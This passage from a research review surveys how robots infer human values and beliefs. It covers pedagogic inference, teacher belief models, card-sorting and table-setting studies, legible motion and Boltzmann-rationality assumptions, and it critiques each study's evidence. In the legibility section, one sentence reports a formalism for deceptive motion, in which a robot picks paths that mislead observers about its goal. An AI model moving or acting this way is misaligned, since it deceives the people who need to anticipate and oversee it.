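3. A pedagogic human teaches the literal robot: P₁(demonstration | reward) ∝ P₀(reward | demonstration).
4. A pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic human: P₁(reward | demonstration) ∝ P₁(demonstration | reward).

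Suppose two routes to the door are equally long and only one crosses the rug. An owner who minds the rug being crossed always avoids it. A literal owner who doesn't mind picks each route half the time, so a literal robot that sees her avoid the rug puts the probability that she doesn't mind at 1/3. A pedagogic owner who doesn't mind crosses the rug 75% of the time, to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic robot that sees her avoid it puts the probability that she doesn't mind at only 1/5. Another round of the same reasoning lowers it to 1/7.

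The robot now has to decide on its own whether to cross the rug. Crossing is worth 3 points if the owner doesn't mind and −1 if she does, and half of all owners mind. Crossing is the better choice if the probability that she doesn't mind is above 25%. The literal robot therefore crosses no matter what she demonstrated, while the pedagogic robot crosses only if she crossed the rug herself in the demonstration.

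| Owner | Robot | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pedagogic | 1.125 |
| pedagogic | literal | 1 |
| literal | literal | 1 |
| literal | pedagogic | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, apart from ties, in every game where both players share a payoff. The pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so the first row is at least as good as the second. The second is at least as good as the third because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. A robot that mistakes a literal human for a teacher therefore does no better than one that makes the opposite mistake.

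The theorem doesn't account for how common each kind of person is, so it doesn't show that a robot should always assume the human is literal. In the rug example, the pedagogic robot earns more on average if more than two thirds of owners teach.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on demonstrations that 60 online participants had given in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants were asked only to earn points. In the other, they knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and they earned a bonus for that person's score.

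As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot learning from literal demonstrators did significantly worse than the literal robot learning from people who were trying to teach. When people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one, but not significantly. The pedagogic robot used a standard model from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these same demonstrations.

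Part of the explanation is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. That was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A mixture of the two models predicted people's behaviour much better, but it did not improve the robot's inferences. Predicting behaviour depends on how probable the behaviour is under the true reward function, whereas inferring the reward function depends on how that probability compares with the behaviour's probability under other reward functions. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example in which the better predictor is worse at inference. The example relies on a prior that doesn't match how often each hidden value occurs, but the warning is relevant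 to any project that judges a model of people by its predictions.

The participants thought they were teaching a person, and people may teach robots differently. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a robot can assume people will teach it skillfully. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead.

### Showing the teacher what the robot knows

A robot can let its teacher see what it has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot learning to put away dishes. It knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The robot would learn the most by asking the teacher to compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't, but the teacher may then conclude that the robot is still confused about stacking.

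Habibian and colleagues model the human's belief as a probability distribution over what the robot might have learned, covering both what it would do and how sure it is about each feature of the task. Their robot chooses questions that give it information and reveal its progress to the person. They found that it learned as quickly as with existing methods while keeping people better informed. People learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen only for its benefit than from random ones.

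Spoken feedback can mislead in the same way. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) describe a robot that says red cards belong in the first pile when it is still unsure whether colour or shape matters. They propose that the robot also say how confident it is, and choose its feedback using a model of what the teacher thinks the robot knows.

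### A model of the teacher inside the learner's belief

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to several agents. In a POMDP, an agent can't see the true state, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states. In an interactive POMDP, the distribution is over pairs of a world state and a model of the other agent. That model can contain the other agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about the first agent.

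After each round, the agent works out what the other agent would have done under each of its models of that agent, and uses this to interpret what it observed. It also works out what the other agent probably saw and updates the beliefs inside each model. Neither agent can read or directly change the other's beliefs, so a learner can correct its teacher's belief only by doing or saying something she observes.

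The nesting could continue forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a chosen level. An agent at level 0 treats the other agent as noise in its environment. With M models at each level, solving the problem to level l means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, which are already hard.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses three levels of belief. The learner has beliefs about the lesson and about its teacher, and each model of the teacher includes what she thinks the learner believes. The paper uses the framework only to track these beliefs, which avoids the most demanding part of the calculation.

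The teacher teaches the learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Each card has a colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values for each. A rule might put red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, with green cards allowed in either, and there are 24 such rules. The teacher places a card, the learner makes a statement about the rule, and they repeat this until the teacher thinks the learner knows the rule and tries to end the session. If the learner doesn't know it yet, the session continues.

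Callaghan and colleagues model two biases. Under the representativeness heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they have in mind. Someone teaching the red and blue rule would keep placing red and blue cards and neglect the cards that rule out shape or number. Under confirmation bias, people look for what fits their existing beliefs, so the same teacher would come to expect statements about red and blue.

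The representativeness heuristic and confirmation bias both change the observation function, the part of the model that gives the probability of an observation in each state. The modified function compares the features of the rule with those of the observation using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A parameter β sets how strongly this similarity affects the function. The function describes what the teacher thinks the learner infers from her cards in the case of the representativeness heuristic, and what she infers from the learner's statements in the case of confirmation bias.

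The learner keeps several models of the teacher with different values of β and gives more probability to those that predicted the card she placed. It then compares its own belief about each feature with the belief that these models say she attributes to it. In simplified notation,

value of a message = b × average of (b̂ × |b − b̂|)

Here b is the learner's actual probability that the feature is part of the rule, b̂ is the probability the teacher thinks the learner gives it, and the average is over the models of the teacher. If the value exceeds a threshold, the learner produces an understanding statement, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape". It then adds a confidence statement, for example that the class could still be fill. Otherwise it makes only a confidence statement, which begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if".

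The formula favours correcting teachers who overestimate the learner. If the learner gives a feature 50% and the teacher thinks the learner is certain of it, the message is worth 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the learner is certain and the teacher thinks it has ruled the feature out, the message is worth 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. But the 2025 proposal focused especially on teachers who underestimate the learner and repeat what it has already mastered.

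### The card-sorting study

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people for an in-person study and analysed the data from 30. They excluded three who hadn't understood the task and two whose software had malfunctioned. Each participant taught three virtual learners, in varying order, and earned a bonus for ending each session soon after the learner had learned the rule.

| Learner | When it makes two statements | What they are |
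|---|---|---|
| Second-order | when its model detects a mistaken belief | an understanding statement and a confidence statement |
| Matched | when the second-order model would have done so | two confidence statements |
| Random | at random times | two confidence statements |

The first hypothesis was that the second-order learner would make teaching more efficient. Participants placed fewer cards before successfully ending the session with the second-order learner than with the matched learner (p < 0.044), but the test across all three learners was not significant (p < 0.082). The pairwise difference would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Premature attempts to end the session showed only a weak trend. There was no significant difference in how many unnecessary cards people placed, how long they thought about each card or how long the session took.

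The second hypothesis was that people would choose more informative cards after the two-statement feedback. Callaghan and colleagues measured how much the learner could learn from each card, relative to the best card available at that point. In the study's clearest result, cards chosen after two statements were more informative with the second-order learner than with the matched learner (p < 0.0025) or the random one (p < 0.003).

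The results didn't support the third hypothesis, that people would feel more confident with the second-order learner. Participants rated its feedback more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others) but not more relevant. They didn't find it easier or more pleasant to teach, and many said the learners seemed indistinguishable.

### The belief model or the message

The matched learner makes it possible to separate the effect of when the learner says more from the effect of what it says. After a single statement, cards were more informative with the second-order and matched learners than with the random one. All three learners used the same type of statement, so Callaghan and colleagues attribute the difference to the belief model's timing.

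This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The belief model needs several cards to detect a bias, so its two-statement feedback always comes late in the session, when fewer highly informative cards remain. Callaghan and colleagues describe adjusting for this when they compare cards placed after two statements. But the same delay means that single statements from the second-order and matched learners come disproportionately early, when informative cards are easier to find, and the researchers mention no adjustment for this.

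The comparison after two statements is better evidence that content matters, because the second-order and matched learners used the same rule for when to speak. But an understanding statement also differs in form from a second confidence statement, because it names what the teacher seems to be teaching and is followed by an alternative she hasn't ruled out. A learner could produce much the same sentence from her last few cards and its own two leading guesses, without modelling her beliefs. The study didn't test such a learner. It also didn't check whether participants had the biases that the model detected, which Callaghan and colleagues could verify only with simulated teachers.

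Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, come closer to separating the two. They study teachers whose picture of the learner is out of date because someone else has taught it in the meantime. For example, one family member may show a household robot where the mug goes, and another may then waste time teaching it the same thing. They measure the gap in bits:

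drift = log₂(possibilities left in the teacher's model / possibilities left in the learner's belief)

If the teacher thinks the learner is still considering eight arrangements, but the learner has narrowed them down to two, the drift is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. An example that she expects to rule out six arrangements may then teach the learner nothing. A message telling her that the learner has already ruled out those six closes the gap without using up a lesson.

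The learner sends each message as a pair of table settings and marks the one it thinks is better. A plain message summarises what the learner believes. A targeted message is the one consistent with the learner's belief that would most reduce the teacher's error. In simulations with four alternating teachers, targeted messages recovered much of the time lost to drift. With 20 or more features, plain messages did no better than sending no messages.

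In the human study, 101 participants taught a robot to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final belief was closer to the correct reward function with targeted messages than with plain messages (p = 0.018) or no messages (p = 0.006). Both effects were small, at 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations of the differences within participants.

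But the final belief also reflects the co-teacher's lessons, so Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured how much participants' own lessons reduced the robot's expected loss from acting on the wrong reward. By this measure, targeted messages were better than none (p = 0.038) but not significantly better than plain ones (p = 0.476). The evidence for modelling the teacher's beliefs, rather than simply reporting the learner's own, is therefore strong in simulation but mixed in studies with people.

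In the simulations, the learner had an exact copy of each teacher's model. With human teachers, the method assumed that people updated their beliefs after each lesson they gave in the same way the learner did, and that they fully absorbed every message from it. Participants had to restate each message in their own words, but could answer "not sure". If they often misunderstood the messages, the learner would have treated unchanged beliefs as corrected.

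## Beliefs about the AI's goals and next actions

The owner who switches her robot off as it turns towards the rug knows that it is going to the door but is wrong about its next move. She expects it to cross the rug, but it is only steering around a chair. People can also be wrong about the robot's goal while correctly predicting its next moves. If the kitchen and the study are at the end of the same hall, someone who wrongly thinks the robot is going to the kitchen will predict its moves correctly until it turns into the study.

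A person's mistake about a robot's goal can mislead a robot that learns from her reactions, just as the mistaken use of the off switch did. The person lets the robot roll down the hall, and if it treats her silence as approval, it wrongly concludes that she wants it in the study.

Knowing a robot's goal often isn't enough to predict its actions. In the user study from *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a simulated warehouse robot has to pick up two objects and leave through one of three doors, and in half of the scenarios it also needs to recharge. An observer who knows which objects it will pick up and which door it will use might still not expect it to stop at the charging station.

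People may also know a machine's goal but not what trade-offs it will make to reach it. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a right turn and brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car prioritizes safety far above speed would expect this, but one who knows only about the turn may be frightened.

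### Simulating a belief or inferring it from behaviour

Brooks and Szafir consider it intrusive and possibly inefficient for a robot to ask people what they expect of it, so they compare two alternatives.

One way to estimate what a person believes about a robot's goal is to simulate her reasoning. The robot starts with her initial belief and updates it as she would after seeing what the robot has done. Brooks and Szafir call this an open-loop model, because nothing the person does can correct it. The robot has to know both her initial belief and what she noticed. If she was looking at her phone when the robot entered the study, it will wrongly infer that she knows where it went.

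The other way is to infer the belief from her actions. Suppose people walking past a robotic arm that is packing a box face a penalty of 2 points of effort for passing close to it and 3 for keeping well away. Someone who suspects that the arm might swing out also expects a 10% chance of a collision, which carries a penalty of 20 points, so her expected penalty for the close path is 4. With β at 1, she keeps away with probability 73%, while someone who trusts the arm does so with probability 27%. If the robot initially considers suspicion and trust equally likely, seeing a person keep away once raises the probability that she is suspicious to 73%, and seeing it again raises it to 88%.

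In general,

P(action | state, model) ∝ exp(Q(state, model, action))

P(model | actions) ∝ P(model) × the product of P(action | state, model) over all her actions

Here a model is one possible view of the robot, and Q is the total reward she can expect after an action if the robot behaves as that model predicts. This is a simplified interactive POMDP, in which each model is a rule for how the robot moves and contains no beliefs about her. The calculation also assumes that her view of the robot does not change while the robot observes her.

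Brooks and Szafir tested this with 102 online participants, who steered a character across a grid to one of three squares in the top row. They had to get past a virtual robot near the middle, and a collision restarted the trial. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the participant's starting square or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, Brooks and Szafir told participants which rule the robot would follow, gave them a practice round and made them predict its move in a sample position. Anyone who answered wrongly had to reread the description.

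They used ten participants' data to set the rewards and tested the method on the other 92. The method gave the correct model the highest probability in 45.2% of trials (25% for guessing) and ranked it in the top two in 78.5% (50% for guessing).

Most errors confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed square, or the random robot with the chasing one. People's actions can reveal a belief only if it affects what they do. People can safely pass right beside either robot in the first pair, because it stands still or follows a known course, but not beside either robot in the second. A method that only distinguished safe robots from unsafe ones, and guessed within each pair, would be right 50% of the time. The 45.2% accuracy may therefore reflect little more than this distinction, although the correct model was the most common answer for each of the four robots.

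Brooks and Szafir also hoped that modelling people's views of the robot would make it easier to infer which square each person was heading for, but it made no clear difference compared with treating the robot as a fixed obstacle. Alignment requires detecting when someone's view of the robot is wrong. The experiment doesn't show how well the method does this, because the researchers made sure that participants had the right view.

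They suggest combining the two approaches, so that the robot simulates how the person's belief changes and then corrects the simulation using her actions. Lee, Sha and Breazeal (2019) had already done this for one simple belief, whether a child telling a story to a robot thought the robot was listening.

### Learning people's predictions from past interactions

The virtual robot's four possible models were written by hand, which would be impractical for motorway driving. Parekh and colleagues instead train a neural network on recorded interactions. They hypothesise that people recognise a broad pattern in a car's behaviour, such as "it's merging", and expect whatever fits that pattern, rather than predicting the car's exact speed and steering angle.

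Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs information from the code. It has three parts:

- an encoder, which takes in the recent movements of both the human and the robot;
- a discrete code, which consists of a few numbers that can each take only a few values (three numbers with two possible values each give 2³ = 8 codes);
- a decoder, which takes the code and the current positions and predicts the robot's next few actions.

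Training minimises the error in predicting what the robot did next and what it did after a randomly chosen earlier moment. Because there are so few codes, each must represent a whole type of behaviour. After training on 2,000 simulated highway interactions, three of the codes corresponded to merging left, merging right and going straight. The robot can fix a code and calculate what someone who has recognised that type of behaviour would expect it to do from any position on the road.

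In the user study, 22 participants completed ten trials on the highway and ten on an obstacle course. In each trial, they watched four full interactions and part of a fifth, then predicted the robot's next three moves from five different positions. Parekh and colleagues measured the difference in direction between the network's predictions and the participants', on a scale from 0 (the same direction) to 2 (the opposite direction). This error was significantly lower for the network than for a standard variational autoencoder, which uses continuous codes (p < 0.01 in both settings). However, when the code for the obstacle course stood for heading to the bottom-right goal, participants sometimes expected the robot to go to the bottom-left one.

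The network was trained to predict what the robot did and never saw any human predictions. Only the small number of codes was supposed to make its predictions resemble a person's. It might therefore have matched the participants better because it was better at predicting the robot, which the participants were also trying to do.

A further test by Parekh and colleagues, using recordings of real traffic at a roundabout and an intersection, makes this more plausible. The network was given one second of two cars' movements and predicted what one of them would do next. It again predicted the car's actual movements better than the variational autoencoder did (p < 0.001). Parekh and colleagues present this as evidence that the network reflects human predictions, but the test didn't compare its predictions with what any driver expected. It would be more informative to test whether people's predictions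 are closer to the network's than to the robot's actual next moves, especially when people are wrong.

The paper's plan for using these estimates depends on people being wrong. If an autonomous car knows that nearby drivers expect it to leave the roundabout, but it is going to stay on, it should make this clear to them. The paper leaves this step to future work.

### Motion that reveals a goal

A robot can make its goal clearer by changing how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion.

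Both definitions assume that people expect robots to move efficiently:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the path)

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost from the current point to that goal, minus the lowest cost from the start to that goal.

Suppose the study door is 4 metres straight ahead of the robot, and the kitchen door is 3 metres to the left of the study door, which puts it 5 metres from the robot. The robot is going to the study, but an observer initially thinks the two doors equally likely. The robot loses 3 points for each metre it travels. Rolling one metre straight ahead adds nothing to its route to the study and only 0.24 metres to its route to the kitchen, so the observer should give the study a probability of 67%. If the robot instead veers right for its first metre, away from the kitchen, it adds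 0.26 metres to the study route and 0.82 metres to the kitchen route, which raises the probability of the study to 84%.

Veering right is more legible but less predictable. Someone who already knew the robot was going to the study would consider that path less than half as likely as the straight one. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

A path's overall legibility is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the real goal as the robot moves:

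legibility = Σ (T − t) × P(real goal | path up to time t) / Σ (T − t)

T is the duration of the movement, so earlier moments count for more. A robot gets a low score if its goal becomes obvious only when the robot is already at the door.

The formula can favour strange behaviour. If the robot first rolled three metres to the right, its route to the study would double in length, but the calculated probability of the study would rise to 97%, because the detour makes even less sense as a route to the kitchen. A real observer might conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the robot may depart from the expected path. In the paper's user studies, exaggerated motion within the limit made the goal clearer, while motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew the goal.

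Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that it improved performance and increased trust and comfort. She also extended the formalism to deceptive motion, since a robot that can predict what people will infer from its path can choose a path that misleads them.

### Teaching people a robot's priorities by example

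A short movement can show which door a robot is heading for, but people may need several examples to learn its priorities. A car on an empty highway drives at the speed limit in its own lane whether it is cautious or aggressive. Huang and colleagues have the car choose situations in which the behaviour that best fits its priorities reveals more about them. To choose these situations, the car needs a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see.

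The simplest model assumes that people do inverse reinforcement learning perfectly, meaning that when they see the car's path, they rule out every reward function for which some other path would have been better. Under this assumption, a single example was enough to teach the car's priorities, because every other reward function would have led to a slightly different path. But people can't see such small differences. If one car passed another vehicle at a distance of 2 metres and a slightly more cautious car passed it at 2.1 metres, hardly anyone could tell which car they had watched.

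Huang and colleagues therefore tried approximate models, in which people compare the path they saw with the best path for each reward function. The difference could be in reward, in physical distance or in strategy (for example, whether the car merged in front or behind). People could then either rule out reward functions whose best path differed too much, or give them less probability:

P(observed path | reward function) ∝ exp(−λ × difference)

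If the difference is in reward, this is the usual Boltzmann formula.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept 161 after an attention check. Participants watched examples of a simulated car's driving that had been chosen using one of the models. They then picked which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations, and their scores also reflected their confidence. The best model used physical distance and assumed that people rule out reward functions. Participants taught with it did significantly better than those taught with the model that assumed perfect inference (p = 0.025). The models based on differences in reward did worst, but the effect of the type of difference was only marginal (p = 0.07).

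Most of the approximate models did little better than perfect inference. Huang and colleagues also chose the best of the five after seeing the scores and tested it on the same data, so the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value suggests. That model also didn't do significantly better than eight examples from randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

This happened because people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. None of the models included this habit. In situations where the car merged behind, these people did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. When Huang and colleagues added examples of every strategy to the best model's selection, participants did better than with random examples (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy were not significantly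 better than ordinary random ones (p = 0.159).

People may sometimes predict a car's next action from what it did before, without forming any belief about its priorities. Huang and colleagues suggest that people might learn the car's behaviour directly, or first decide which strategy it will use and then fill in the details. The second suggestion is close to the hypothesis that Parekh and colleagues later built into their network. If either suggestion is right, a robot can't safely infer what someone thinks it values just because she predicts its actions correctly.

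### Explaining goals while learning them

The car in these experiments already had its priorities and only had to convey them. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied robots that had to learn what a person wanted while explaining their current estimate of it.

In their game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across a map of 20 by 20 squares to find a safe path. The scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect resources. The researchers tell the commander, but not the scouts, how much each goal counts, as percentages that add up to 100. In each round every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it.

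The scouts assume that accepted proposals fit the commander's values better than rejected ones. They also assume that she is teaching them and so tends to choose the answers that bring their estimate of her values closest to the truth.

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned 135 participants to three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief reason for each, such as that the route was among the fastest. The third saw a full explanation, which also covered what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's values was changing. The researchers compared rankings of the four goals using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

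| What the commander saw | Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the commander's values (τ) | The commander's estimate of the scouts' values |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | did not improve during the game |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | improved, and levelled off three quarters of the way through |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | improved the most, and levelled off halfway through |

The scouts' own estimates levelled off after a quarter of the game. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means two rankings agree on 75% of pairs of goals, and a τ of 0.2 means they agree on 60%.

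Commanders who saw only proposals watched the robot scouts throughout the game but got no better at judging the scouts' goals. So people don't always infer a robot's goals from its behaviour, even when they can observe a lot of it.

Full explanations gave commanders a more accurate picture of the scouts' values than brief ones, but didn't help the scouts learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have been too busy to use the extra detail, or that accepting or rejecting three proposals was too crude a way to express what they knew. Another possibility is that explanations helped mainly by describing the routes, since a commander who knows that a route is fast can judge it correctly without knowing what the scouts believe about her.

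The experiment doesn't show whether modelling the commander as a teacher helped, because the scouts in all three groups used the same learning rule. The scouts also never used her answers about what she thought they valued.

Explanations made no significant difference to trust in this game, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. People may also doubt a robot's stated reasons. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared robots that told people what to do with robots that explained their own behaviour. Commands worked best, and people continued to trust the robot that gave them, but many participants questioned whether the explanations were true. A robot that assumes people believe whatever it tells them will therefore sometimes be wrong about what they think.

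A person may fail to teach a robot what she wants even if she knows exactly what it believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Shi and colleagues, starts from the teaching game of Fisac and colleagues, in which the human knows the robot's belief about her values. In the new paper, the simulated human instead has to estimate that belief from the robot's actions. She keeps 100 guesses and gives more weight to those that explain what the robot just did. The robot still interprets her actions as if her estimate were correct.

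In a simulated cooking task, the human's estimate of the robot's belief came to match that belief after about 260 steps with β, her rationality, at 1, 140 steps at 5 and 80 steps at 10. With β at 0.5, her actions were so erratic that neither her estimate nor the robot's belief settled. But the robot ended up more confident of the right recipe with β at 5 than at 10, from which Li and colleagues infer that a highly rational human may be worse at choosing actions that teach.

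None of these experiments involved a language-model agent, and some of the methods would be easier than others to apply to one. A coding agent's software can record every message and file change shown on the user's screen, which would help the agent simulate what she has seen, though not what she has read. Inferring her beliefs from her actions would be harder, because she may do little except approve or interrupt a step. If she stops the agent as it opens a file of passwords, she may think it is about to send them somewhere, when it was only looking for a server address in the same file. A brief explanation beforehand might have prevented the misunderstanding, if she read and believed it.

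## How rational the human is assumed to be

The methods described so far allow a person to be wrong about an AI system, but they still rely on her to reason well in other ways. Researchers often call her rational or noisily rational, which runs together four assumptions:

- choice: given her beliefs, she picks what is best by her own values;
- updating: she revises her beliefs correctly when she sees new evidence;
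- foresight: she can work out what the AI will do if it pursues a given objective;
- mutual knowledge: she knows how the AI interprets her actions, and the AI knows how she chooses them.

The robot's owner can violate any one of these and still satisfy the others. Her choice is irrational if she knows the robot will leave tracks on the rug and would prefer it to go round, but still sends it straight across out of habit. Her updating is irrational if she finds fresh tracks every evening and stays just as sure that the dog made them. Given that belief, it makes sense for her to shut the dog out and leave the robot alone.

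She may also know the floor plan and the robot's abilities perfectly and still write a reward function that produces behaviour she doesn't want. Suppose she gives −1 for each step, a further −0.5 for each step on the rug and 10 for reaching the door, and expects the extra penalty to keep the robot off the rug. Crossing the rug takes four steps, two of them on it, and returns 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. Going round takes six steps and returns 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot crosses. She had all the facts she needed to predict this, but she didn't calculate the two returns.

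Mutual knowledge can fail even when both sides reason perfectly. For example, if two routes are equally long and only one crosses a rug, an owner who doesn't mind the rug being crossed may happen to take the other. A robot that thinks she is teaching will wrongly infer that she does mind. Milli and Dragan studied this mistake.

### What each framework assumes

The biased-teacher model in the table is the one that Callaghan and colleagues used in their card-sorting study.

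| Framework | Choice | Updating | Foresight | Mutual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation alignment (basic algorithm) | Yes: she accepts only reward functions that would work in her own domain | Not needed: her domain can be wrong for any reason | Yes: she expects optimal behaviour and can work it out in her own domain | One way: the robot knows her domain and how she plans |
| Trajectory beliefs | Boltzmann choices based on expected return | Not needed, but her beliefs must be probabilities that add up to one | Not needed: she judges past behaviour | One way: the learner knows her beliefs |
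| Feature-based belief models | Her ratings add up her values, weighted by believed strength | Not needed, and her beliefs may contradict each other | Not needed | One way: the learner has her belief model or one that covers it |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Yes, or Boltzmann choices in the version by Fisac and colleagues | Yes: she keeps track of the robot's belief | Yes | Both ways |
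| Biased-teacher model | Roughly: she picks cards that she expects to teach the rule | No: confirmation bias distorts what she learns from the learner's statements | Partly: she may misjudge what the learner concludes from her cards | One way: the learner has several candidate models of her |

In every framework, the AI has some knowledge of how the person thinks, but only cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also requires the person to know how the AI thinks. Dropping an assumption about the person usually makes the AI's task harder. For example, if she doesn't reason perfectly, the AI has to know how her reasoning goes wrong.

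Lang and Forré put the fewest restrictions on beliefs. A reviewer in their framework can be 80% sure that a page works and 50% sure that it is broken, which no probability distribution over trajectories could represent. But her rating must be linear in these strengths, so a 10% suspicion of a security hole has to count for a tenth as much as certainty. Suppose a hole is worth −5 to her and she takes off 2 points for a 10% suspicion, when she should take off 0.5. The learner then estimates that a hole is worth −20 to her. It could correct this by recording the strength of her suspicion as 0.4, since strengths don't have to be probabilities, but only if its model of her included her overreaction to small risks. Lang and Forré also acknowledge that people may be unable to express their values as an explicit number.

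### Mistakes that Boltzmann rationality tolerates

When researchers allow for bad choices, they usually assume Boltzmann rationality. Under this model, a person may choose badly on any occasion, but is never more likely to choose a worse option than a better one.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far real behaviour can depart from this model before a learner draws the wrong conclusion. The learner has unlimited data and chooses a reward function under which its model of people predicts exactly the behaviour it observed. The paper judges this reward function by two standards. The looser one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the real reward function, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

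By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any departure from the formula, provided that the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. The stricter standard allows only a wrong value of β.

For example, suppose that sending the robot round the rug is worth 4 points to its owner, sending it across is worth 2, and keeping it still is worth 0. She sends it round 60% of the time, keeps it still 30% of the time and sends it across 10% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that going round is best, but wrongly infers that she prefers keeping the robot still to sending it across. If a chair then blocks the way round, the robot stays still, although crossing would be worth 2 points more to her.

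The assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no error, even by the looser standard. Skalse and Abate place a third common model, maximum causal entropy, between the other two.

All of these models fail if the learner is wrong about the transition probabilities or discount factor that the person is using. If an owner wrongly believes that the robot gets stuck on the rug, she plans with different transition probabilities from those the learner assumes. Adjusting β can't fix this, because her belief makes her avoid the rug every time. The learner therefore needs a model of her beliefs as well as an allowance for noise.

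Skalse and Abate were more surprised that the discount factor matters so much, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose someone picks a reward of 2 now over a reward of 3 in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9⁵ = 1.77 to her, so her choice makes sense. A learner that assumes 0.99 would value it at 2.85, and would have to explain her choice by underestimating how much she wants the later reward.

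These results concern exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities to do less damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces exact agreement with an error threshold and derives how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error exceeds that threshold.

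### Noise in what the person foresees

Mechergui and Sreedharan also apply the Boltzmann formula to foresight. In an extension of the basic algorithm, the person has one policy in mind, which may not be optimal, and the probability that they picked a given policy rises exponentially with its value. The robot considers every policy whose probability is above a chosen cutoff.

This makes the lists of candidate states longer. A state now counts as a possible goal if at least one of these policies visits it, and as possibly forbidden if at least one avoids it. In the rug example, the owner may have had the six-step route in mind or a slightly longer one. Every square on only one of these routes goes on both lists. Since the robot can't both visit a square and avoid it, it has to ask about each of these squares.

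A robot that allows for imperfect planning may have to ask many more questions. The cutoff is also hard to choose, because the formula spreads probability over complete policies. An 11 × 11 grid with four moves on each square has about 7 × 10⁷² policies, and many of them differ only on squares that the robot never reaches. Mechergui and Sreedharan used only the basic version in their experiments.

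### Modelling particular biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured in simulation what it costs to treat a biased person as merely noisy. They started from the Bellman update, a standard calculation for planning:

value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

A rational planner repeats a calculation until the values it produces stop changing. Chan and colleagues represent each bias as a change to one part of that calculation.

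| Part of the calculation | Biases |
|---|---|
| Taking the highest value | Boltzmann noise |
| Averaging over next states | Optimism or pessimism, illusion of control |
| Reward | Loss aversion, combined with reduced sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding reward and future value | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Three forms of short-sightedness |

Optimism and the illusion of control are errors of belief, since the person is wrong about how likely each outcome is.

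The main test used 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for up to 30 steps, and the learner calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues chose simulation because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer, and because real people have a mixture of biases.

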